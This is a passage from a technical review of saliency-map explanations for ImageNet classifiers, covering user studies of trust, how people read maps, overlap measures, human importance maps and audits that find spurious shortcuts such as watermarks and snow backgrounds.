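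Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. They argue that people tend to believe a prediction when given an explanation for it. But their study had no group without maps. Because the class names were hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information to judge by, so they compared their results with chance instead.

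For the distinction task this is a reasonable substitute, because people guessing among four classes would be correct about a quarter of the time. It is less suitable for the agreement task, because people who generally trust computers might accept well over half of the predictions without seeing any explanation. If they accepted 63% of them, right or wrong, then Grad-CAM would have raised acceptance of right predictions by about 8 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by the same amount. The maps would then have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and something else would have caused the high acceptance of wrong predictions.

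The 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues compared people who saw maps with people who saw only the network's confidence scores, with class names visible. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, where half of the labels were right, people accepted 62.33% of labels with only confidence scores, 64.26% with Grad-CAM and 61.97% with the conspicuous-object map. On dogs, acceptance rose from 66.67% with only confidence scores to 69.10% with Grad-CAM and 73.27% with extremal perturbation. People therefore accept too many answers even without a map. Maps add little to this on everyday objects but can add more on breeds that people can't tell apart, where they have less knowledge of their own to check the network's answer.

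### Preferences and stated trust

After the tasks, Kim and colleagues told participants their scores and asked how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, people wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points for self-driving cars. These averages cover all four methods, so they aren't specific to saliency maps, and the choices were hypothetical. Still, participants valued the explanations even after learning how poorly they had done with them, and valued them more for uses where mistakes would be more serious.

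Neither a preference for a map nor a rating of trust can show that the map improves decisions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from networks trained in three ways, using small photographs and pictures of clothing from outside ImageNet. One of the statements they rated was that they trusted the classification on the basis of the explanation. Such trust is desirable only when the classification is right, so the ratings are hard to interpret without separating right classifications from wrong ones.

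In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) treat users' opinions, users' performance and mathematical measures as separate ways of evaluating a map. They applied all three to LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation in a study with 166 participants, each of whom worked with one method. Performance needs to be tested directly because mathematical measures predict it poorly. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, measures of how well a map overlapped the object had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy.

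People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports this for explanations other than saliency maps. In one of its studies, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident.

### Explanations that show matching parts

If people accept wrong answers because a map shows only where the evidence is, showing them what the network compared the photograph with might help. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that make such a comparison. The software finds the 50 training images most similar to the photograph and reranks them using five pairs of matching patches. The most common class among the top 20 becomes the answer. The explanation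 is up to five training images from that class, with the matching patches marked.

About 700 people judged answers from these classifiers, from a simpler one that compares whole images, and from an ordinary ResNet-50 with no explanation. Half of the answers were right.

| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, label and confidence only | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Whole-image comparison, similar images | 75.76% | 64.75% |
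| Patch comparison, first version | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| Patch comparison, second version | 77.23% | 69.72% |

On ImageNet, the group without explanations was the most accurate. On birds, the matching patches helped, mainly because people rejected more of the network's answers. With the second version, they rejected 53.45% of wrong answers, compared with 41.22% for ResNet-50 and 33.22% for whole-image comparison. They also accepted fewer right answers, 85.99% compared with 89.87% for ResNet-50. Extremal perturbation had the opposite effect on dogs, so an explanation can make people either more sceptical or more trusting.

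Each group judged a different classifier's answers on different photographs, which may explain some of the differences, and also why similar training images did worst on ImageNet here after doing best in the 2021 experiment. No group saw saliency maps, so the results don't show that matching patches are better than maps.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also tried dividing the work between software, which automatically accepted the answers with the highest confidence, and people, who judged the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by about 2.5 points both for ResNet-50, with no explanation shown (from 86.11% to 88.63%), and for the second patch classifier (from 85.36% to 87.89%). People and a network can therefore be more accurate together than the network is alone, with or without explanations, because they make different mistakes.

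Showing people what the network detected can also mislead them if that information is wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested classifiers that first list named features of a bird and then use them to choose a species. When the list contained more errors, people were more likely to reject a correct classification. Letting them correct the list almost removed this effect.

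### When maps help, do nothing or harm

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance on images of all kinds. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect in at least some respect and 29.8% found harm. The figures total more than 100% because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They also don't account for the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so the 55.3% is not the chance that a map will help.

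Whether a map helped people depended more on the task than on the method that produced the map. In tasks about the network, such as predicting its output or finding its biases, maps helped mostly when the network was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as deciding what it shows, they helped only when the network was right. Grad-CAM's gain on ImageNet fits the second pattern because it came from people accepting correct labels. Müller concedes that the two kinds of task are hard to separate, and a question like "Is this label right?" could count as either.

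Maps helped most reliably when people needed to know where to look. In two studies, people who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test. The maps highlighted visible differences that a beginner would have missed.

Saliency maps show people where to look, which helps little when they can already see the object. This is why Müller found no convincing benefit when people named everyday objects. Knowing where to look is also not enough when people have trouble interpreting what they see. In one study, maps didn't help people estimate ages from photographs of faces, probably because they knew that wrinkles mattered but not how to work out an age from them.

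Saliency maps can do harm when they highlight a believable location for a wrong answer. Outside ImageNet, one medical study found that maps helped doctors when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in normal images. Another study found that people with maps agreed more often with the network's low-confidence answers and less often with its high-confidence answers. Maps can also slow people down.

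The quality of the maps often made little difference to people's performance. In the study of faces, people estimated ages equally well with normal and distorted maps. Faithfulness can still matter, because performance on a task that doesn't depend on location can't show whether a map highlights the right place. Location was essential when people searched for defects in a simulated factory inspection, and there misplaced highlights made them less accurate than no highlights did.

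## How people read a saliency map and how it compares with human attention

To learn from a saliency map, a viewer has to see which parts of the photograph it marks and then work out what they imply about the network. Experiments where people predict or judge a network's answers measure only the combined result of these two steps. Other studies look at how people interpret the map itself, or compare maps with regions people have marked.

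### How the display changes the judgement

Zhao and colleagues studied whether people think a map fits the object in a photograph. They used ResNet-50 to compute Grad-CAM maps for images from ImageNet-S, which includes outlines of the objects. They made maps for the network's top five labels and chose cases where the fit was debatable.

Of the 90 participants, a third saw binary masks, which show only the area above a threshold. Another third saw five contour lines, and the rest saw heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, participants looked at one photograph and nine versions of its map, made with different settings such as a higher or lower threshold. They selected every version that covered the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts.

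Three measures describe the fit between the highlighted area S and the object G, where the bars count pixels:

share of the object covered = |S ∩ G| / |G|

share of the highlight on the object = |S ∩ G| / |S|

intersection over union = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

Intersection over union is 1 for a perfect match, but it doesn't distinguish a highlight that is too large from one that is too small. Suppose a beagle fills 20 of the 100 squares in a picture. A map that highlights the whole dog and 60 squares of lawn has an intersection over union of 20/80 = 0.25. A map that highlights only five squares on the dog's head also gets 5/20 = 0.25.

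Participants were more tolerant of highlights that were too large than ones that were too small. They accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered most of the object but also a lot of background, and 2.41 when it covered only a small part of the object. If a network relies on only the beagle's head, a faithful map may look worse to people than one that also covers the lawn.

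The type of display mattered more as the fit improved. For each increase of 0.1 in intersection over union, participants accepted about 0.9 more of the nine contour displays, 0.8 more of the heatmaps and 0.4 more of the masks. Contours and heatmaps show which areas have weaker scores, so viewers can discount those areas, whereas a mask gives every highlighted pixel the same weight. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks, in which the upper and lower body appeared as separate patches.

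The settings could also change how well the same scores seemed to fit the object. People preferred a higher threshold, which shrinks the highlight, when it was too large, and a lower one when it was too small. For masks and contours, they were also less likely to accept high-entropy maps, whose scores are spread over many levels instead of forming one sharp patch. Participants knew what the object was and didn't have to infer the network's answer, so these results are about plausibility.

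### What viewers compare a map with

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting the network to classify an image as they would. They then compare the saliency map with the explanation they would have given. If the map resembles their own explanation for "beagle", they become more confident that the network classified the image as a beagle.

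The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σₖ [p(e | k, x) × P(k | x)]

Here x is the photograph, e is the saliency map, c is a class and k runs over the classes being considered. P(c | x) is the viewer's belief before seeing the map. The other term, p(e | c, x), is higher when the map is closer to the viewer's own explanation for class c:

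p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity is the cosine between the map and the average region people draw for the class, and λ controls how quickly the term falls as the two diverge.

Suppose a photograph shows a beagle with a tennis ball, and a viewer is 80% sure that the network answered "beagle" and not "tennis ball". The map highlights the ball. Its similarity is 0.2 to the region people draw for "beagle" and 0.9 to the one they draw for "tennis ball". With λ = 3, the exponential terms are about 0.09 and 0.74, and the viewer's belief in "beagle" falls to

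(0.8 × 0.09) / (0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.74) ≈ 0.33

If the map instead highlighted a watermark in the corner, its similarity to each region might be 0.1. The two terms would then be equal, and the viewer would remain 80% sure of "beagle". The theory therefore implies that a single faithful map of an unexpected shortcut can leave a viewer's belief unchanged. It doesn't cover what people learn from a series of maps, such as those that helped participants discover the background rule in the husky experiment.

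Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, some from ImageNet and others from a collection of natural images that are difficult for ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 had classified 30 of the 89 correctly. Participants judged whether the network had given each photograph its true label or a plausible alternative. Forty-one people did this without saliency maps and 46 did it with them. Separate groups drew the regions that mattered for each label.

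Without maps, people chose the true label in 73% of trials, far more often than the network did. Maps raised their prediction accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong but lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the map.

The theory's predictions for individual images correlated at 0.86 with the participants' answers. Some of this match comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers had measured in the group without maps. But adding the map comparison lowered the average squared error by 0.014, from what the published figures imply was about 0.035. Measuring similarity by summing pixel-by-pixel differences gave slightly worse predictions.

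The drawings are a weaker part of the test. Participants were told to draw around the named object for the true label, but around the regions they believed the "robot" had attended to for the alternative label. The first instruction produces an outline of the object, which may differ from how a person would explain the network's answer.

### Three questions that one map can seem to answer

The explanation a person gives also depends on the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies questions by whether they ask about one class or a contrast between classes, and by how broad the category is. For a photograph of a husky, a viewer might ask "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "Why dog?"

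Suppose a network adds up evidence from three parts of the photograph. In the table, the contrast is the difference between the two breeds' logits, and the score for "dog" is their average.

| Part of the photograph | Adds to "husky" | Adds to "shih-tzu" | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue eyes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pointed ears | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

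An ordinary map for the "husky" logit shows what contributes to that logit, and the muzzle is brightest. A viewer who wants to know what separates a husky from another breed could conclude that it was the muzzle, which contributes nothing to the difference between the two logits. A map of that difference would leave the muzzle blank and might look wrong to someone expecting evidence of a dog. Both maps would be correct, so a map needs a caption that states whether it explains one logit or the difference between two.

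The question also affects how to test a map. Removing the muzzle could make the probability of "husky" fall sharply without changing which of the two breeds the network favors. Elisha and colleagues therefore test contrastive maps by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the gap between the two classes' probabilities. They also use WordNet, a database of word meanings, to group the ImageNet classes into broader categories such as "dog" and test maps for those. These tests replace the removed pixels with black by default, so they have the usual problem of showing the network unfamiliar images.

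### Scoring a map by its overlap with the object

Researchers often compare maps with objects that annotators have outlined, because this needs no participants. Besides intersection over union, two common measures are the pointing game and the share of map mass. A method's pointing game score is the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The share of map mass is the fraction of the map's total positive score that falls inside the object's outline. Unlike intersection over union, it doesn't need a threshold, but its chance level depends on the object's size, so a score of 0.5 is poor for an object that fills most of the image and good for a small one.

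All three measures give a map a higher score for highlighting the object, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the object. Intersection over union is also higher for maps that cover the whole object. Suppose a dog fills 20 of the 100 squares in a picture. One network relies only on four squares showing the dog's ears, and another relies only on 40 squares of snow. The table compares faithful maps, which give equal scores to the squares each network uses, with maps that highlight the whole dog.

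| What the network uses | Map | Pointing game | Intersection over union | Share of map mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | Ears only | Hit | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ears | Whole dog | Hit | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | Snow only | Miss | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | Whole dog | Hit | 1 | 1 |

The map of the whole dog gets a perfect score for both networks, although it is wrong for both. The faithful map of the snow gets the lowest possible score, even though it would be the most useful for finding the shortcut.

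Overlap and faithfulness measures can also rank methods differently in real networks. Murphy and Shrestha measured the share of map mass for ResNet-50 on 879 ImageNet-S images. The table compares this share with the correlations from their removal test on random groups of pixels. Integrated Decision Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that gives more weight to the parts of the path where the logit changes fastest.

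| Method | Share of map mass on the object | Correlation with changes in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.488 | −0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.567 | −0.001 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.596 | 0.080 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.614 | 0.021 |

SmoothGrad puts more of its score on the object than Integrated Gradients does, but its scores don't predict the changes at all. Integrated Decision Gradients puts the highest share on the object, but Reveal-IG predicts the changes almost four times as well. The removal test has its own faults, so the table can't be used to tell which method is most faithful, but it shows that a good overlap score can't replace a test of faithfulness.

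### Human importance maps

An outline doesn't show which parts of an object matter most for recognising it. To collect this information, Linsley and colleagues used ClickMe, in which people marked the most important parts of objects in ImageNet photographs. Averaging several people's marks gives a human importance map, in which a dog's face, for example, scores higher than its back.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compares these maps with those of many ImageNet networks. It computes the rank correlation between the human map and the network's map, then divides the average correlation by the agreement among people's maps. For example, if the average correlation is 0.3 and the agreement among people is 0.6, the alignment is 50%.

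Among networks more accurate than the convolutional network DenseNet-121, saliency maps aligned less with human importance maps as accuracy rose. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trend on Clicktionary, an earlier set of human importance maps. More accurate networks may rely on different evidence than people do, or the saliency method may describe these networks less well. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

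The 2022 paper also introduces the neural harmonizer, which trains a network to match the human maps. It adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = classification error + w × (mismatch between the network's map and the human map)

The weight w controls how much the mismatch counts. The comparison covers several scales, from fine detail to broad areas. Networks trained this way were better aligned with people and more accurate on ImageNet, though the gain in accuracy was minimal for EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network.

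*Adversarial alignment* (2023) uses the same procedure to train 14 networks. The table gives its results for some of the convolutional ones.

| Network | Weight w | ImageNet accuracy | Human alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 77.17% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20 | 77.51% | 52.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 1 | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 10 | 75.4% | 73.2% |

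Even after this training, the ResNet-50's alignment was less than half the agreement among people. For ConvNeXt, increasing the weight tenfold left the alignment unchanged and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

For a network trained to match human maps, a high alignment score mainly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't prove that the network recognises objects as people do, because logit gradients can change while the predictions stay the same. Altering the parts of an image that people marked, and checking whether the network responds more than one trained without human maps, would give stronger evidence.

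### Does a larger network give better-placed maps?

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks of different sizes, including two transformers. They tested the networks on one dataset of pet pictures, which are similar to ImageNet's, and two of chest X-rays. Every task had two classes, and they converted all the images to greyscale.

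One of their measures, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The table gives the results on pets for ResNets trained from scratch.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.368 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.360 | 0.341 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.373 | 0.331 |
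| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.411 | 0.345 |

ResNet-101 did somewhat better with Grad-CAM, but larger networks had no consistent advantage across the methods and datasets. DenseNet-201, for example, scored lower with Grad-CAM than the smaller DenseNet-121. Pretraining on ImageNet made more difference for pets, raising ResNet-50's Grad-CAM score from 0.373 to 0.458, but it didn't consistently help on the X-rays.

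The pet fills 29.7% of the average image, so a random ranking would score about 0.30. The gradient maps did only slightly better, although the networks classified the pets almost perfectly. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that networks may use cues outside the annotated regions, but noisy maps would produce the same low scores. Either way, high accuracy and large size are not good reasons to expect a map to highlight the object.

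### What preference ratings measure

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested preference and performance in a 2026 study with 43 participants and photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. They compared their own method, MorphoSHAP, with Grad-CAM and two methods that compute Shapley values for a hierarchy of regions.

For each photograph, participants first saw one heatmap and a masked image that revealed only the heatmap's highest-scoring area, and tried to identify the object. The revealed area was the same size for every method. Participants then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation".

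| Method | Objects identified | Chosen as the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |

People chose MorphoSHAP about four times as often as Grad-CAM but identified slightly fewer objects with it, so they weren't simply choosing the map with the most recognisable part. They were asked to avoid highlights too broad to be informative, which probably made them less likely to choose Grad-CAM because of its coarse grid.

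Participants could not judge whether an explanation was faithful, because nothing they saw showed what the network had used. They could only compare the heatmaps with the photograph and the correct label. If people judge a map by its resemblance to their own explanation, as Yang and colleagues propose, this procedure will favour maps that highlight the object neatly. Identifying the object from a masked image doesn't test faithfulness either, since it shows only that a person can recognise the visible part.

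Preference ratings can still show which colours or outlines people find easiest to read, and which of several equally faithful maps they would rather use. For those purposes, it helps to keep the saliency scores fixed and vary only the display, as Zhao and colleagues did, because otherwise people may be choosing the explanation they already believe.

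## Audits that look for shortcuts in ImageNet networks

High test accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because validation and test images often contain the same misleading cues as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, 2026). Auditors have to find a suspicious cue and then confirm that the network uses it, which they usually do by changing the images.

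### The husky and wolf study

The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a pre-trained Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

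The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

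| | Before seeing LIME | After seeing LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Almost half of the students had suspected the snow before they saw an explanation, but they all suggested other patterns too, so LIME supported one of their several suspicions. The study had no group that looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so some of the 13 students who noticed the snow only afterwards may have done so just because they looked again. The later husky experiment by Colin and colleagues had a comparison group, and several kinds of saliency map helped there. But snow is an easy cue to find with saliency maps, because it is large, visible and separate from the animal.

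### Clustering the maps of a whole class

Nobody can inspect a map for each of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1k. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used software to sort the maps first. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Their method extends an earlier one called spectral relevance analysis, and they applied it to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet-1k:

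1. Compute a layer-wise relevance propagation map for each photograph in a class.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use the links to place similar maps close together.
3. Divide the maps into clusters and calculate how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread within each one. Average this separability score over several ways of clustering.
4. Rank the classes by their scores and have a person inspect the most distinct clusters.

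The photographs in one "garbage truck" cluster all had the same watermark in a corner, and the saliency maps highlighted it. Clusters in the "carton" class revealed a watermark in Chinese characters, and clusters in the "stole" class revealed the heads of shop mannequins. Many "laptop" photographs showed the same computer from the same angle on a white background.

The score indicates where to look but doesn't identify shortcuts by itself. In "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good examples of the class, and only the third, which showed men's bare upper bodies, looked like a shortcut. When Anders and colleagues checked some classes by hand, the score was a good guide to which of the 20 highest-scoring classes contained a suspicious cue, but it was little better than chance among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-scoring ones. Even a very low score didn't guarantee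 that a class was free of shortcuts.

The maps helped more with finding shortcuts in this audit than in most, because the software grouped photographs by what the maps highlighted. A person still had to recognise what the photographs in a group had in common. Some groups might have formed without the maps, since nearly identical pictures of a laptop are similar by any measure.

To test whether the cues mattered, Anders and colleagues pasted them into every validation image from a 100-class subset of ImageNet-1k. They compared two copies of the network. They fine-tuned one on unchanged images and the other after adding the cue to images from many classes, so that it no longer predicted a single class.

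| Class | Cue | Result of adding the cue to every validation image |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern of interlocking pieces | Accuracy collapsed, but recovered to about 50% in the corrected copy |
| Carton | Watermark in Chinese characters | The corrected copy did clearly better |
| Stole | Mannequin head | The corrected copy did slightly better |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the corner | Little effect on either copy |
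| Carton | Small watermark at the bottom right | Little effect on either copy |
| Stole | Rounded corners of the picture | Little effect on either copy |

Half of these cues therefore had little effect, even though the maps had led the researchers to them. The small watermark at the bottom right may have mattered little because training often crops the edges of images. The "garbage truck" result surprised Anders and colleagues. The map may have exaggerated the watermark's influence, or the watermark may raise the score only when the photograph also shows a truck.

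The large effects also have more than one possible explanation. A jigsaw pattern pasted over a photograph hides part of the object, and the corrected copy of the network had been trained on such images. Counting how many altered photographs the network relabels as "jigsaw puzzle" would test the shortcut more directly.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) splits each explanation into several parts. One part separated images affected by a Chinese watermark from unaffected ones with an AUROC of 0.909, so it gave the affected image the higher score in about 91% of random pairs of one affected and one unaffected image.

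### Asking people which features belong to the object

Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021) started from the network's internal features instead of its saliency maps. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, because people can often recognise what the features of such a network respond to. For each class, they took the 2,048 features in the last layer before the logits, multiplied each feature's average value by its weight for that class, and chose the five with the largest products.

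Online workers then judged each feature from three kinds of picture:

- the five photographs that activated the feature most strongly
- heatmaps showing where in those photographs the feature was active
- versions of the photographs that the software had altered to activate the feature even more strongly

The heatmaps resemble class activation maps but show a single feature instead of the evidence for a class. One heatmap showed that a feature responded to the ground and not to the water or the sky. Another covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the altered photograph made clear that the feature responded to the wires. No workers did the task without heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps helped.

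The audit covered 1,160 features, five for each of 232 classes. Five workers judged each feature, and a majority rated 160 features as spurious, across 93 classes. All five features were rated spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". These figures aren't rates for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi selected the classes partly for their unusually high or low accuracy.

To confirm that ordinary networks used the features, they added random noise to the highlighted areas, rather than black patches, because a network might react to the patch itself. For "drake", a male duck, a standard ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on the unaltered photographs. Noise on any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the core areas, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

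In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious area lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core area. One such pair of areas is enough for a class to be counted, so the count makes the problem look more severe than an average would. Across classes, noise on core areas and noise on spurious areas lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two.

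Adding noise to an area of an image shows whether a network is sensitive to that area, but not whether the cue there is enough to produce the answer. When noise is added to the water around a duck, the duck is still in the image, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network would answer "drake" for a pond with no duck.

### Photographs that contain only the shortcut

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a network assign a class label to a photograph that doesn't show the object. For example, four ImageNet networks classified pictures of bird feeders without any birds as "hummingbird".

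Their search also used a robust ResNet-50. In this network, products of feature values and weights add up to a class's logit. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of these products that vary most among the class's training photographs. A subgroup, such as hummingbirds at a feeder, often has its own component, and each component adds a known amount to the logit.

For each class, the software chose ten components and generated an image for each, starting from plain grey and increasing that component's contribution. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

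1. The generated image mainly showed something other than the class object.
2. The five training photographs with the highest values all contained that thing.
3. Grad-CAM maps, computed for the component instead of the whole logit, mostly highlighted areas outside the object.

The work took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. The saliency map was only one of the three conditions, and suggestions of a cue came mainly from the components and generated images.

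To confirm the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Networks labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". They labelled a bee on a bird feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. These errors are stronger evidence than masking because the photographs have no pasted patches or holes.

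The researchers turned 100 of the features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each. A network's score is the chance that it gives a higher class probability to an ordinary test image of the class than to one of these photographs, so a network unaffected by the cue should score close to 1. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet-1k and 0.910 when pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, in which some of the cues are classes themselves.

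The set proves that a bird feeder can be enough to cause an error, but the scores don't measure how often this happens in everyday use, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified.

SpuFix uses these components to correct the network's predictions. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the logit whenever that contribution is positive. If a feeder contributes 4 of the 9 points in a "hummingbird" logit, the corrected logit is 5. SpuFix raised the robust network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The improvement is further evidence that these components contributed to the errors.

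### Hiding the object

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi's *Hard ImageNet* (2022) focuses on classes with strong spurious cues and provides outlines of their objects. A researcher can use an outline to hide the object and check whether the network still gives the same label. If it does, something else in the picture must be enough to produce that label. This test doesn't need a saliency map, because the outline determines which pixels to hide.

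Neuhaus and colleagues point out that outlining objects accurately takes a lot of work. The shape of the hole left by removing an object can also reveal its class, as in the pixel-removal tests. Covering the object with a rectangle instead can hide much of the surroundings.

*Corner Cases* (2025) introduces Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a variant of ImageNet for studying the effects of object size and position. It reports that ImageNet is biased towards large, centred objects and that background cues tend to be stronger when the object is smaller. An audit that uses only typical ImageNet photographs could therefore underestimate how much a network would rely on the background in other photographs.

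### Tests with a planted background

The researchers in these audits already suspected shortcuts and had time to investigate. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps would lead people to reject a faulty network.

They first trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs on photographs from outside ImageNet. They placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned the shortcut. Most of the 15 methods tested produced maps that gave high scores to the background, so these maps contained evidence of the shortcut.

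In a separate task, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the conditions.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
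|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who judged the network with the background shortcut said the map did not highlight the part they expected. Some still recommended the network, and with Integrated Gradients its median rating matched that of the network with no planted fault. People were more decisive about the other faults, which they detected mainly from wrong labels. Checking labels works poorly for detecting a shortcut, because a network can label every image correctly by using the background.

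Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs. People might use the saliency maps more in a task where they can't judge the label themselves.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how prior knowledge of a spurious signal affects its detection. They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dog breeds, and trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50. Each faulty network used one of three signals to predict a single class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

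They confirmed the shortcut without using saliency maps. They added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the linked class, and measured how often its answer changed to that class. They classed a network as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They then compared the maps in three situations:

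- For images with a known signal, they checked whether the faulty network's map highlighted it. The maps could reveal tags and stripes but were less effective for blur.
- For images without the signal, they compared maps from the faulty and normal networks. If the maps look alike, someone who doesn't know about the signal has nothing to notice. None of the methods reliably revealed the fault.
- For images with the signal, they checked whether the normal network's map also seemed to show reliance on it. The maps were prone to such false alarms.

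The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

No explanation helped the people who knew nothing about the signals. Among those who did know, only concept activation was effective, and only for visible signals. This method tests how sensitive the network is to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. SmoothGrad was not effective even when people had been warned about the signals. The maps could therefore contain evidence of a known, visible shortcut without helping people make the right decision.

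### Why it helps to have a suspicion

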